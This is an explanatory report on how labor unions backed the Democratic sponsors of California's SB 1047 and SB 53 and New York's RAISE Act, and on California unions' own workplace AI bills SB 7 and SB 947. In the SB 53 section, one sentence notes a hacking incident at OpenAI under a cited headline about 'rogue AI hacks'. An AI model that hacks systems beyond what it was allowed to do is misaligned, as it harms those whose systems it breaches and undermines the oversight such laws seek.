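# Labor unions and the Democratic sponsors of frontier AI safety bills

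## The AI safety bills and how unions take positions on them

A frontier AI safety bill imposes duties on companies that develop the most advanced AI models, to prevent catastrophic harm such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) that California and New York were setting the de facto rules for these companies while Congress struggled to agree on a federal standard. Democrats wrote the bills in both states. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote California's SB 1047 and then SB 53, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act. Much of the technology industry fought the bills, and the three legislators looked for allies elsewhere. Some labor unions joined them, which is a little surprising, since few union members work on frontier models and unions' own worries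 about AI are mostly about jobs, workplace surveillance and copied voices.

SB 1047 came first, in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train at a computing cost above $100 million, plus costly modified versions of them. That June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noted that no model that advanced was yet known to exist. The text that passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, to write and follow a safety protocol, and to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on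 critical infrastructure. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, 2024, and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected mainly that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which drew on the report of a working group that Newsom had convened after the veto. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor". The same 10^26 threshold applies, but the main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and a report with each new model. The bill does not specify a standard for them to meet. Developers must also report critical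 safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

The debate over how narrow SB 53 should have been has since reopened. The law did not cover a hacking incident at OpenAI, which Wiener called a mistake, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). That same month, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, his office announced next steps on mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

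New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, passed the legislature in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, after lawmakers agreed to a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that aligned the act with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The final text uses the same thresholds as SB 53 and, like it, requires a published framework, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of SB 53's 15 days (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, to enforce the rules, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and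 $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and registration for large developers was already open in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

All three bills impose duties on developers of frontier models, and SB 1047 also imposes them on companies that rent out computing power. None of the bills would create new obligations to workers for a warehouse that schedules them by software or a studio that clones an actor's voice. The California bills contain a few clauses of interest to labor. SB 53, for example, gives unions seats on the body planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. But a union that backs such a bill is mostly working outside its usual business, so it matters how much effort it spends.

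### The labor bodies involved

"Labor" is made up of many organizations that often disagree. The most familiar kind is the single union, which represents workers in particular jobs. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) organizes health care workers, janitors and public employees, among others, and its state council, SEIU California, represents it in Sacramento. SAG-AFTRA represents actors, broadcasters and other performers. A single union can act fairly quickly on a new issue because it only has to consult its own members.

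A state labor federation is slower to take a position than a single union, but its position carries more weight. It is the state-level umbrella body of the AFL-CIO, the main national federation of American unions. California's is the California Federation of Labor Unions, and New York's is the New York State AFL-CIO. Legislators pay attention to a federation because it lobbies and endorses candidates on behalf of many unions at once. For the same reason, a few member unions with something to lose can keep it from taking a position. Members can still take their own positions, so a federation's silence does not reveal what any one of them thinks.

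The building trades are construction unions, such as those of electricians, ironworkers and pipefitters. They have their own councils and a distinct interest in AI because their members build data centers. An electrician may see a few years of steady work in an AI company that an actor sees mainly as a threat. The building trades don't necessarily oppose safety bills, though. The District Council of Iron Workers registered its support for SB 53, although it represents only one of the trades.

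### Degrees of commitment

Unions that "supported the bill" may have done anything from sending a form letter to threatening to withhold campaign money. The forms of support below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. Silence. The union takes no public position.
2. Registered support. The union files a position with the legislature, and committee staff add its name to the list at the end of the official bill analysis.
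3. A letter to the governor. The union asks the one person who can still stop the bill to sign it.
4. Lobbying and member mobilization. The union's lobbyists raise the bill with legislators, and its members testify, call or turn up.
5. Acting as sponsoring organization. The union proposes the bill, helps to draft it and lobbies for it as its own.
6. Tying endorsements or money to the vote. The union lets legislators know that their position on the bill will affect its help at the next election.

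The steps run from least to most demanding for the union. Filing a position takes a staff member perhaps an afternoon, and nobody is likely to hold it against the union later. A letter to a governor uses up some goodwill with an official whose signature the union wants on other bills in the same weeks. Lobbying takes time away from the union's own bills, and a union that ties its endorsement to a vote may have to stop endorsing an ally who votes the wrong way. Unions need not take the steps in order. SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1047 although it had not been on the Assembly committee's support list that June.

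In most of the country, a bill's sponsor is the legislator who introduces and carries it. California's records call that legislator the author and use "sponsor" for an outside group that brings the bill to the legislator. Three groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group. SB 53 had the same sponsors, except that the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. None of these groups is a union, so labor did not reach the fifth step, sponsorship, on either of Wiener's bills.

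### What each side stands to gain

Union support can help a Democratic legislator win votes from other Democrats, many of whom rely on labor at election time, but the sponsors of these bills may not have needed that help. The Senate sent SB 1047 to the Assembly by a vote of 32 to 1. The bill received 48 yes votes there, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and needed 41 of the chamber's 80. The Senate sent SB 53 to the Assembly by 37 to 0. SEIU California's registered support may have made some of those votes easier to win, but the totals don't show whether it did.

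Unions also help show that a bill has broad support. The June 2024 support list for SB 1047 had 39 names, mostly AI safety groups, research outfits and small technology companies. A skeptical legislator could fairly have asked whether anyone else wanted the bill, and support from a union of janitors and home care workers is a good answer. Wiener plainly cared about this. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he praised a coalition that stretched "from Hollywood to women's groups to youth activists". Allies with members can also offset some of the influence of opponents' money. Gounardes and Bores complained of opponents "who spent millions" against the RAISE Act when they announced its signing in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

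Pressure on the governor was probably the most valuable help a union could give. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after the legislature passed it, and Hochul could get the RAISE Act rewritten because it could not become law on schedule without her. Democratic governors hear constantly from technology companies and have reason to listen, and large unions are among the few other groups that can expect the same hearing. Still, Newsom's 2024 veto came despite union pressure, which suggests that this help has limits.

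In return, a union may ask for a clause in the safety bill itself, such as protection for whistleblowers or a seat on a public body. It may want the legislator to vote for or co-author a workplace bill of its own. Or it may want nothing specific and be building a relationship with someone who looks likely to rise. Such bargains are hard to prove because hardly anyone writes them down. A legislator who receives a union's letter in June and votes for the union's bill in August may have made a deal, but a Democrat from San Francisco or Brooklyn would quite likely have voted that way without the letter. Convincing evidence would be a clause that appears after a union asked for it, a public statement linking the union's support to what it received, or a vote that breaks with the legislator's earlier record.

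### Reading a support list

Most of the available information about registered support in California comes from the bill analyses that committee staff write before each hearing. At the end of each analysis, staff list organizations by position. The June 2024 analysis of SB 1047 used four headings: support, support if amended, opposition, and oppose unless amended. The second and fourth are for groups whose position depends on changes to the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was listed under "support if amended".

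SEIU California was the only union on the June 2024 list for SB 1047. The September 2025 list for SB 53 had only SEIU California, the state labor federation and the Iron Workers' council from labor. Committee staff seem to have noticed the change. Their 2025 summary described the bill's backers as a coalition that included labor, while their 2024 summary mentioned only "a variety of advocacy groups".

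A union missing from these lists may have had no view, not yet filed one, disagreed internally, or been saving its effort for something else. Its absence does not imply opposition, because unions can register opposition to a bill and none did so on either list. SAG-AFTRA is the best example of how absence can mislead, because anyone who judged by the June list alone would have wrongly concluded that it was indifferent to SB 1047.

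A union's name in a committee analysis can also mislead, because each analysis covers one version of a bill for one hearing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's (2024) analysis of SB 1047, for example, covers the March 20 version for the April 2 hearing. LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists four more amended versions after the Assembly committee's hearing on June 18, the last dated August 22. SEIU California's place on the June list therefore doesn't prove that it had read or approved of the version that reached Newsom.

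The staff analysis of SB 53 from September 11, 2025 covered amendments made the previous week and warned that "some advocates may not have had time to update their positions". The amendments removed the independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. A union might well have cared about the last change, but its listed position could still be based on a letter about the earlier, stronger bill.

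California's lists don't show how strongly a group feels about a bill, since each name gets one line whether the group filed a form or spent months lobbying. The number of entries is also a poor measure of support. The SB 53 list has 56, but three of them are "Encode", "Encode AI Corporation" and "Encode Justice". Staff quote some letters at length, which can show why a group took its position, but in the two Assembly analyses they quoted only sponsoring organizations, technology companies and trade associations. Readers have to look at the unions' own letters and statements to learn their reasons. In New York, readers need those sources even to learn whether a union supported a bill, since bills there do not come with lists like California's.

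## How SEIU and SAG-AFTRA came to back SB 1047

SB 1047's first union supporter was the District Council of Iron Workers of the State of California and Vicinity. It was already listed as a supporter when the Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on April 2, 2024, two months after Wiener introduced it. SEIU California signed on within the next eleven weeks. SAG-AFTRA waited until September, when the bill had passed both houses and was awaiting Newsom's signature, but quickly became the most vocal union in the campaign.

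### SEIU and the Iron Workers

The committee analyses collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show how both support and opposition grew over the spring and early summer. The counts below use the lists as staff printed them, including a few duplicates, and exclude groups whose position depended on amendments.

| Hearing in 2024 | Unions in support | Supporters listed | Opponents listed |
|---|---|---|---|
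| Senate Judiciary, April 2 | Iron Workers | 41 | 9 |
| Assembly Privacy, June 18 | SEIU California | 39 | 19 |
| Assembly Judiciary, July | SEIU California, Iron Workers | 49 | nearly 180 |

The Iron Workers probably still supported SB 1047 in June, although the table shows them dropping out that month and returning in July. Four other supporters are missing from the June list and return in the same way. One is the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and had sent the Senate committee suggestions for improving SB 1047. The institute is unlikely to have withdrawn its support for a couple of weeks. More likely, the five groups had not yet written to the new committee when its staff made their list. So at least one other union may well have backed the bill in June, although the Assembly Committee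 on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed only SEIU.

SEIU California's reasons are harder to establish. In July, staff quoted at length from the Latino Community Foundation's letter of support, but not from either union's. The foundation had joined in the same weeks as SEIU, so its letter may hint at the union's reasons. In the quoted passage, the foundation praised CalCompute and complained that a handful of corporations dominate the technology industry, but didn't mention biological weapons or cyberattacks. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's three sponsoring organizations, had argued similarly in April that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control access to computing power and large models. SEIU, which represents janitors and home care workers, could accept that argument without having any view on whether AI might help someone build a weapon.

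Economic Security California Action also looks like the most natural link between SEIU and the bill, since the other two sponsors were an AI safety group and a youth group. But this is a guess, and SEIU might equally have become involved through Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat who would have dealt with its lobbyists on many other bills. The Iron Workers' motives are no clearer. CalCompute might one day have needed a data center for their members to build, but the union is unlikely to have backed such a contentious bill for a computing cluster the state had not yet funded.

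Signing on probably required little of SEIU, but its name became more useful as the summer went on. Between the June and July hearings, the number of listed opponents rose roughly ninefold. The new opponents included dozens of startups, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains new companies. The list of supporters grew by only ten in the same weeks, and most of those ten had already been listed in April. With so many small companies opposed, a union's name helped show that the bill had wider backing.

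By the end of September the sponsors were claiming support from more unions. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, lists SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, the Iron Workers, the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW) and the California Federation of Labor Unions. The last two had not been on the July list. The sponsors had an interest in a long list and did not explain what either organization had done for the bill, but they would have been foolish to name a union that could contradict them. The claim is probably true, though the federation and the UFCW may have done no more than send a letter.

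The federation is the most important name here because it speaks for many unions and had its own workplace bills to push that year. If the sponsors were right, the federation already backed Wiener in 2024, as the Iron Workers certainly did. Labor's support therefore grew less between SB 1047 and SB 53 than a comparison of the June 2024 and September 2025 lists suggests.

### SAG-AFTRA's letter

On September 10, 2024, SAG-AFTRA asked its 160,000 members on X to support SB 1047. The next day, Garrison Lovely reported in The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) that the union had also written to Newsom. The National Organization for Women (NOW), a feminist group with about 500,000 members, had written to him too, as had Fund Her, a political committee that helps elect progressive women in California. Newsom had until September 30 to sign or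 veto the bill.

SAG-AFTRA cited its members' experience in supporting SB 1047. It wrote that it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses", and pointed to members whose likenesses had been stolen or had turned up in deepfake pornography. It also said the bill would make developers test their models and guard against disasters such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or the development of a biological weapon. It concluded that policymakers had "a responsibility to step in and protect our members and the public", and that SB 1047 was "a measured first step".

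SB 1047 covered only catastrophic harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon, so it would not have stopped the deepfakes that SAG-AFTRA complained about. Actors have no special knowledge of weapons or power grids. But they could credibly tell Newsom that they had met AI's harms before most people had, and that nobody had protected them until they fought for it. In 2023 they had gone on strike partly over AI, and had won a rule that studios must get a performer's informed consent before making a digital replica (a computer-made imitation of a real person's voice or likeness) and must pay for its use. That history gives some reason to doubt that companies will take precautions before anyone makes them, though it doesn't show that a large model could cause a catastrophe.

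NOW had also worked against deepfakes before backing the bill. Its president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge that she saw SB 1047 as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable. The National Association of Voice Actors, which is not a union, supported both causes in a letter on its website, *Governor Newsom Time for AI to progress*. The letter thanks Newsom for signing a bill against election deepfakes and asks him to sign SB 1047 and AB 2013. AB 2013 would make developers publish information about their training data.

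NOW pressed Newsom harder than SAG-AFTRA did, at least in the passages The Verge quoted. Nunes reminded him that women had voted for him "time and time again" partly because of his support on issues such as reproductive rights and equal pay. The quoted parts of SAG-AFTRA's letter contain no similar reminder, and there is no sign that the union tied any endorsement or money to his decision.

The number of SAG-AFTRA members who answered the appeal on X is unknown. The sponsoring organizations counted more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September urging him to sign. Even if every caller had been a SAG-AFTRA member, which is very unlikely, they would have made up only 2.5 percent of the membership. Many members live outside California, though, and had less reason to call.

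### The entertainers' letter

Two weeks later, more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians signed a separate open letter to Newsom, which became better known than the union's. They wrote that grave threats from AI were no longer "the stuff of science fiction", and that the bill's "billionaire opponents" were dismissing concerns that many leading engineers and academics shared. The signatories included Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal and the songwriter Diane Warren. The Los Angeles Times covered the letter in a report that Government Technology reprinted. By the day of the veto, the sponsors counted more than 180 artists in support.

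Some of SAG-AFTRA's leaders signed the letter, including Sean Astin, a member of its national board. So did J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes and Judd Apatow, producers who hire actors and are usually on the other side in negotiations with the union. The letter therefore shows that part of the entertainment industry wanted the bill, but it is weaker evidence of what organized labor wanted. Newsom could also reasonably assume that few of the signers would change their politics over an AI bill.

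Individual union leaders did campaign for the bill, however. Frances Fisher, who sat on SAG-AFTRA's negotiating committee, posted in support of it, as did Hamill and Mark Ruffalo, according to the Daily Dot. When the sponsors announced the veto, they offered reporters interviews with the union's secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher, and three members of its national board (Astin, Frances Fisher and Jason George). This suggests that the union was doing more than keeping up good relations with a state senator.

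### Who approached whom

It is not publicly known who first brought SB 1047 to SAG-AFTRA. It may have been the sponsoring organizations, Wiener's office or the union's own members.

The sponsors were recruiting well-known people that month. On a campaign page, *Help spread the word!*, they asked creators and influencers to record short videos urging Newsom to sign, and offered talking points, draft scripts and feedback. But the page links to The Verge's report on SAG-AFTRA's letter, so this version of it is later than the letter. It shows how the sponsors worked with influencers after the union had backed the bill, but doesn't show that they recruited the union.

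By September 29 the two sides were working closely together. Reporters could arrange interviews with SAG-AFTRA's leaders about the veto through the Center for AI Safety's press contact, which suggests that the leaders had agreed to this in advance. The timing of the first letters also looks coordinated, since The Verge obtained SAG-AFTRA's, NOW's and Fund Her's together. But the timing could be a coincidence, because advocates generally write to a California governor in September, when he decides on most of the year's bills.

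SAG-AFTRA's members may not have needed much persuading. Several of the actors who campaigned had been active in politics for years, and the strike had made AI a familiar subject in the union. An actor on the board could have raised the bill without anyone in Sacramento asking. There is even less evidence of how SEIU came to back it, because the union's support appeared on a committee list without any public campaign.

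Who suggested SAG-AFTRA's letter matters for judging what Wiener owed the union, though it matters little for judging whether the union meant what it wrote. He owed the union a small favor if his office asked for the letter, but he may have owed nothing if the union's board members came up with the idea themselves. There is no evidence from 2024 that he promised anything in return.

### The union's own bills

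SAG-AFTRA had two AI bills of its own in the legislature that year, and they concerned its members far more directly than SB 1047. AB 2602 covers contract clauses that let a company use a digital replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiations. SAG-AFTRA called it the first bill of its kind in the United States. Under AB 1836, anyone who wants to use a digital replica of a dead performer in a film, television show, video game, audiobook or sound recording must first get the consent of the performer's estate.

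The two bills wrote the gains of the 2023 strike into law. A union contract binds only the companies that sign it, while a statute also applies to audiobook publishers and game studios that have never dealt with SAG-AFTRA. Under AB 2602, whether a union represents a performer can also determine whether a contract clause is valid. SB 1047 offered SAG-AFTRA no comparable benefit. Its whistleblower protections would have helped engineers at AI companies, who are not in the union.

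Both bills cleared the legislature at the end of August, as did SB 1047. SAG-AFTRA called both "a legislative priority for the union" and said it looked forward to Newsom's signature. Newsom signed them on September 17 at the union's headquarters in Los Angeles, with its president, Fran Drescher, beside him. Joely Fisher and the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, stood behind them. He had not yet decided whether to sign SB 1047.

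### What the support cost SAG-AFTRA

One explanation for SAG-AFTRA's late support is that by September it had political capital to spare, because it no longer needed legislators' votes for AB 2602 and AB 1836, the bills its lobbyists had spent the summer on. It was not on SB 1047's support lists in June or July, while those bills were still before the legislature, and it wrote in support within two weeks of their passage. Backing SB 1047 was also unlikely to cause conflict with its members' main employers. The opponents listed in July included Google, IBM and many startups, but no film studio in its own name.

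The dates don't fit this explanation perfectly. When SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom about SB 1047, he had not yet signed either of the union's own bills. If the union had only been using influence left over from those bills, it would have waited another week. Perhaps it already knew that they were safe, since the governor's staff would have had to plan the signing event at its headquarters in advance. Or perhaps its leaders cared enough about SB 1047 to take a small risk. Either way, they did more for the bill after the signing than before it. By September 24, The Verge was calling the union one of the bill's most prominent supporters.

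A less flattering explanation is that Newsom could keep SAG-AFTRA reasonably happy without signing SB 1047, because he had already given it the two bills it cared about most. The entertainers seem to have suspected that he might treat those bills as a substitute. In their letter, which The Verge quoted, they told Newsom that they were "genuinely grateful" for the two replica laws, but that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists"; it was about "protecting everyone".

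There is no direct evidence that Newsom did. The replica bills were popular enough to pass on their own merits, and he might well have signed them and vetoed SB 1047 even if the union had never mentioned it. There is also no sign that SAG-AFTRA agreed to go quiet in return for his signing its two bills, since its leaders became more active afterward. Even without a bargain, Newsom could have seen that a veto carried little political risk. He could not run again in 2026, and the union had just appeared beside him at a celebration and had made no public threat.

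Both explanations are probably partly right. SAG-AFTRA's own bills had already passed the legislature, which helps explain why the union joined so late. Once Newsom signed those bills, the union had less leverage over him, just as it began to campaign hardest.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, twelve days after the ceremony at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest models and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and what they can do. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and promised that California would "not abandon its responsibility".

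The unions reacted quietly to the veto, at least in the bill's own campaign. The sponsors' release on the veto has statements from Senator Scott Wiener and from officials of the three sponsoring organizations, but none from a union. It mentions the five labor organizations only in a long sentence about the coalition, between youth leaders and Hollywood artists. Wiener's office printed the same four statements and didn't name a union. SAG-AFTRA's leaders were willing to give interviews, so they had not abandoned the bill. Still, neither SAG-AFTRA nor SEIU appears to have visibly punished Newsom for the veto.

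SAG-AFTRA wrote in September, when the bill's text was final and a union could only ask Newsom to sign or veto it. Anthropic, an AI company that the bill would probably have covered, had raised its complaints while the bill could still be amended. It won a round of amendments that The Verge described as a direct response to those complaints, and then told Newsom that the benefits of the revised bill "likely outweigh its costs". SAG-AFTRA may not have wanted any amendments.

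The legislature had already passed SB 1047 comfortably before the letter, so more votes would have mattered only for overriding a veto. An override takes two-thirds of each house, which is 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had received 48. A determined labor campaign might conceivably have won the other six, but California legislators almost never override a governor, and Democrats had little desire to humiliate one from their own party.

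The decision was now Newsom's, and The Verge suggested that it might come down to "raw power politics". The unions faced unusually strong opponents. Google, Meta and OpenAI had written against the bill, as had people labor normally counts as allies, including Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California also opposed it. With his party divided, Newsom could veto the bill without seeming to side with industry against Democrats. SEIU had nearly two million members nationwide, and SAG-AFTRA's included celebrities, but neither union had made anything conditional on his signing the bill.

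An earlier letter from SAG-AFTRA might have done more. If the union had joined in June, Newsom would have heard from actors through the summer, as he was hearing from investors and technology companies, and possibly before he had made up his mind. It might also have given Democrats such as Pelosi some reason to hesitate before opposing the bill in public. But the union would have been lobbying for SB 1047 while its own bills still needed votes, so its delay is understandable.

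The late campaign may have affected how Newsom vetoed the bill. He accepted that the risks were real, while some of the bill's opponents had dismissed them as speculation, and he committed himself to further work. That made it easier for Wiener to try again the next year. Actors and unions probably contributed to this, but so did AI researchers, the polls and Anthropic's letter, and we can't separate their effects.

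## The workplace AI bills that California unions sponsored themselves

While Wiener was carrying SB 1047 in 2024, the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored at least four AI bills of its own, each with one or more of its member unions. AB 2286, sponsored with the Teamsters and the transport union SMART, would have required a human safety operator on heavy driverless trucks. SB 1220, with SEIU, would have kept AI from replacing staff at call centers that help people with public benefits. SB 1446, with the UFCW, would have set staffing rules for grocery stores and drugstores and made employers give notice before introducing technology that automated workers' core tasks. The federation also sponsored AB 2602, SAG-AFTRA's digital replica bill.

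SB 1047 was not on the federation's list of priority bills. The federation may still have backed it, as the bill's sponsors claimed, since an organization can support far more bills than it has time to lobby for. But SEIU and the UFCW, which the sponsors also counted as supporters, each had a bill on the list about their own members' jobs. The federation's lobbyists would naturally have spent their time on those.

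Each of the four bills protected particular kinds of workers. In 2025 the federation sought rules for almost every workplace in the state on algorithmic management, the use of software to schedule, monitor, evaluate, discipline or dismiss workers. It backed three bills, according to LAist's *Three bills would protect California workers from AI management*. SB 7 dealt with automated decisions, and AB 1331 and AB 1221 with surveillance. The federation had given more than $2.1 million to state legislators in 2024.

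### SB 7 and the 2025 veto

State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat who had co-founded the AI caucus in Congress, wrote SB 7 and named it the No Robo Bosses Act. It regulated automated decision systems, the legal term for software that makes or assists decisions about people. His first version would have barred employers from relying primarily on such a system to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss anyone without human oversight, according to *McNerney Introduces the 'No Robo Bosses Act' to Ensure Human Oversight*, from his office. It would also have let workers appeal the system's decisions and stopped employers from punishing them for what software predicted they would do.

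The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups objected to the appeals process, and McNerney removed it that summer. He said in August that he was doing so to make the bill cheaper. Legislative staff had estimated that enforcing SB 7 against private companies could cost the state $600,000 or more, and the appropriations committees can quietly kill a bill because of its cost.

The version that passed had three main requirements, which the federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, and other supporters described in a letter urging Newsom to sign it (Gonzalez, Velasco, Griffing and colleagues, *SB 7 (McNerney)*, 2025). First, an employer had to notify workers before using an automated system for decisions about their employment. Second, a human had to review any decision to discipline or dismiss a worker or deactivate an app-based worker's account, and provide corroborating evidence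 for it. Third, workers could obtain 12 months of their own data once a year and check it for mistakes. SB 7 would also have banned some uses, such as inferring a worker's religion or disciplining workers for unionizing (Bloomberg Government, *AI Rules on Firing, Disciplining Workers Passed in California*, 2025).

The Assembly passed SB 7 by 45 to 17 on September 11, 2025, and the Senate gave final approval the next day by 28 to 9, according to *CA Legislature OK's McNerney's 'No Robo Bosses Act' to Ensure Human Oversight*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. SB 53 had left the Senate that year without a no vote. SB 7 probably drew more opposition because restaurants, farms, hospitals and cities would have had to comply with it, while SB 53 affects a handful of AI companies.

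SB 7 also drew support from many more unions than SB 53 did. Nineteen union bodies signed the letter to Newsom, including SEIU, the UFCW, the nurses and the firefighters. Three of them had been on the support list for SB 53 a few weeks earlier.

The letter cited a ResumeBuilder survey in which 20 percent of managers who used AI to make decisions about workers let it decide without any human input. ResumeBuilder sells help with résumés, and its survey doesn't show how many workers lost their jobs that way. The letter also gave more concrete examples. Drivers for Amazon Flex, a delivery app, reported being fired over traffic jams and locked apartment complexes, and nurses on gig apps said they had been deactivated for missing shifts when they were sick.

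Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13. In his veto message, which staff reprinted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), he agreed that unregulated use of these systems could harm workers in some cases. But he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought some restrictions were too broad, such as the ban on using customer ratings as a system's main input, which he said would take away a useful way of rewarding good employees.

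Newsom did not object to SB 7's central idea, that a human should check before software gets somebody fired. So McNerney and the federation knew fairly clearly what a second bill would need to leave out.

### SB 947 and what labor gave up

McNerney's second attempt, SB 947, was public by February 2, 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings* (2026). The federation was again a sponsor, this time with the Teamsters. SB 947 dropped the earlier requirement that employers notify workers before using a system, a change that Local News Matters called a "nod to Newsom".

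The federation also pressured Newsom. On February 4, Gonzalez announced at a news conference near the state capitol that the federation would sponsor or support two dozen AI bills that year. Liz Shuler, the president of the national AFL-CIO, and the heads of five state labor federations joined her. One was from Iowa, traditionally an early state in presidential primaries. Many people expected Newsom to run for president in 2028, and Gonzalez said that union members would have little motivation "to walk precincts" for someone who ignored what was taking their jobs. No union is known to have tied its election help to the governor's decisions in this way for SB 1047 or SB 53.

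Even so, the federation had to accept a much weaker bill. The table compares the May version in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026) with the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

| Subject | SB 947 in May 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees only |
| Human check | Independent investigation by a human reviewer | Human corroboration, which may use the same data as the system |
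| Predicting behavior | Ban on using predictions for employment decisions | No general ban |
| Pay | Limits on using a worker's individual data to set pay | No limits |
| Customer ratings | Ban on using them as the main basis for employment decisions | No ban |
| Access to data | Copy of 12 months of the worker's data | Description of the data |
| Lawsuits | Workers and their unions could sue | Only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law |

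The first row may matter most, because the Amazon Flex drivers in the 2025 letter will get nothing from SB 947 unless the law counts them as employees. The word "deactivation" still appears once in the signed text, in an enforcement clause, and looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.

The human check also changed substantially. The May text would have required the reviewer to investigate independently. The signed text lets a supervisor corroborate a system's output with the data that produced it. This will catch a system that misreads its data but may miss one whose data was wrong.

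The May version of SB 947 would have barred employers from using software to "predict or take adverse action" against workers for exercising their legal rights, but the signed text changed "or" to "and". In June, Assembly staff had described a product called Perceptryx, which uses a "Union Vulnerability Index" to flag workplaces where staff might organize. Under the signed wording, an employer could apparently buy such a forecast without breaking this part of the law, as long as it did not act against anyone. Other labor laws might still apply.

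Labor did win some concessions. The Assembly committee replaced a broad exemption for federal contractors with a narrower one for aircraft development and national security. If someone shows that an employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system. A union contract can waive the law only if it offers its own protection from algorithmic management, which gives unions something to bargain with.

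Most of the cuts match objections businesses had raised. In letters quoted in Capitol Weekly's *Shaping AI's effect on employment in California*, the Chamber argued that companies sometimes need to drop a contractor immediately, for example to stop a seller of counterfeit goods. It also said banks use predictions to assess fraud risk, and that any misstep would lead to "costly litigation for even the smallest of employers". McNerney replied that contract workers "probably need the most amount of protection", and that nobody should be punished for something they hadn't done. The final bill still left out contractors, the general ban on predictions and the right to sue.

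Local governments had less success. Aaron Avery, who lobbies for California's special districts, such as water and fire districts, said his group had asked the bill's supporters for examples of public employers abusing these tools and received none. The complaint is reasonable, but the signed law still covers cities, counties, schools and the state.

Gonzalez had told Capitol Weekly that the federation was working closely with Newsom's administration on a bill that his staff could recommend he sign. That may explain why the federation accepted such deep cuts. The Assembly passed SB 947 53 to 14 on August 30, with eight more yes votes than SB 7 had received. The Senate agreed 28 to 10 the next day, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Newsom signed the bill on September 30, and its requirements take effect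 on July 1, 2027.

SB 947 was one of nine AI bills that labor leaders pressed Newsom to sign. He signed seven and vetoed the other two, which dealt with health care, as Johnson reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026). Some of the seven came from individual unions rather than the federation. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) credited the nurses' union with a law that keeps licensed professionals in charge of clinical decisions, and the state university faculty's union with one that stops AI from replacing its members.

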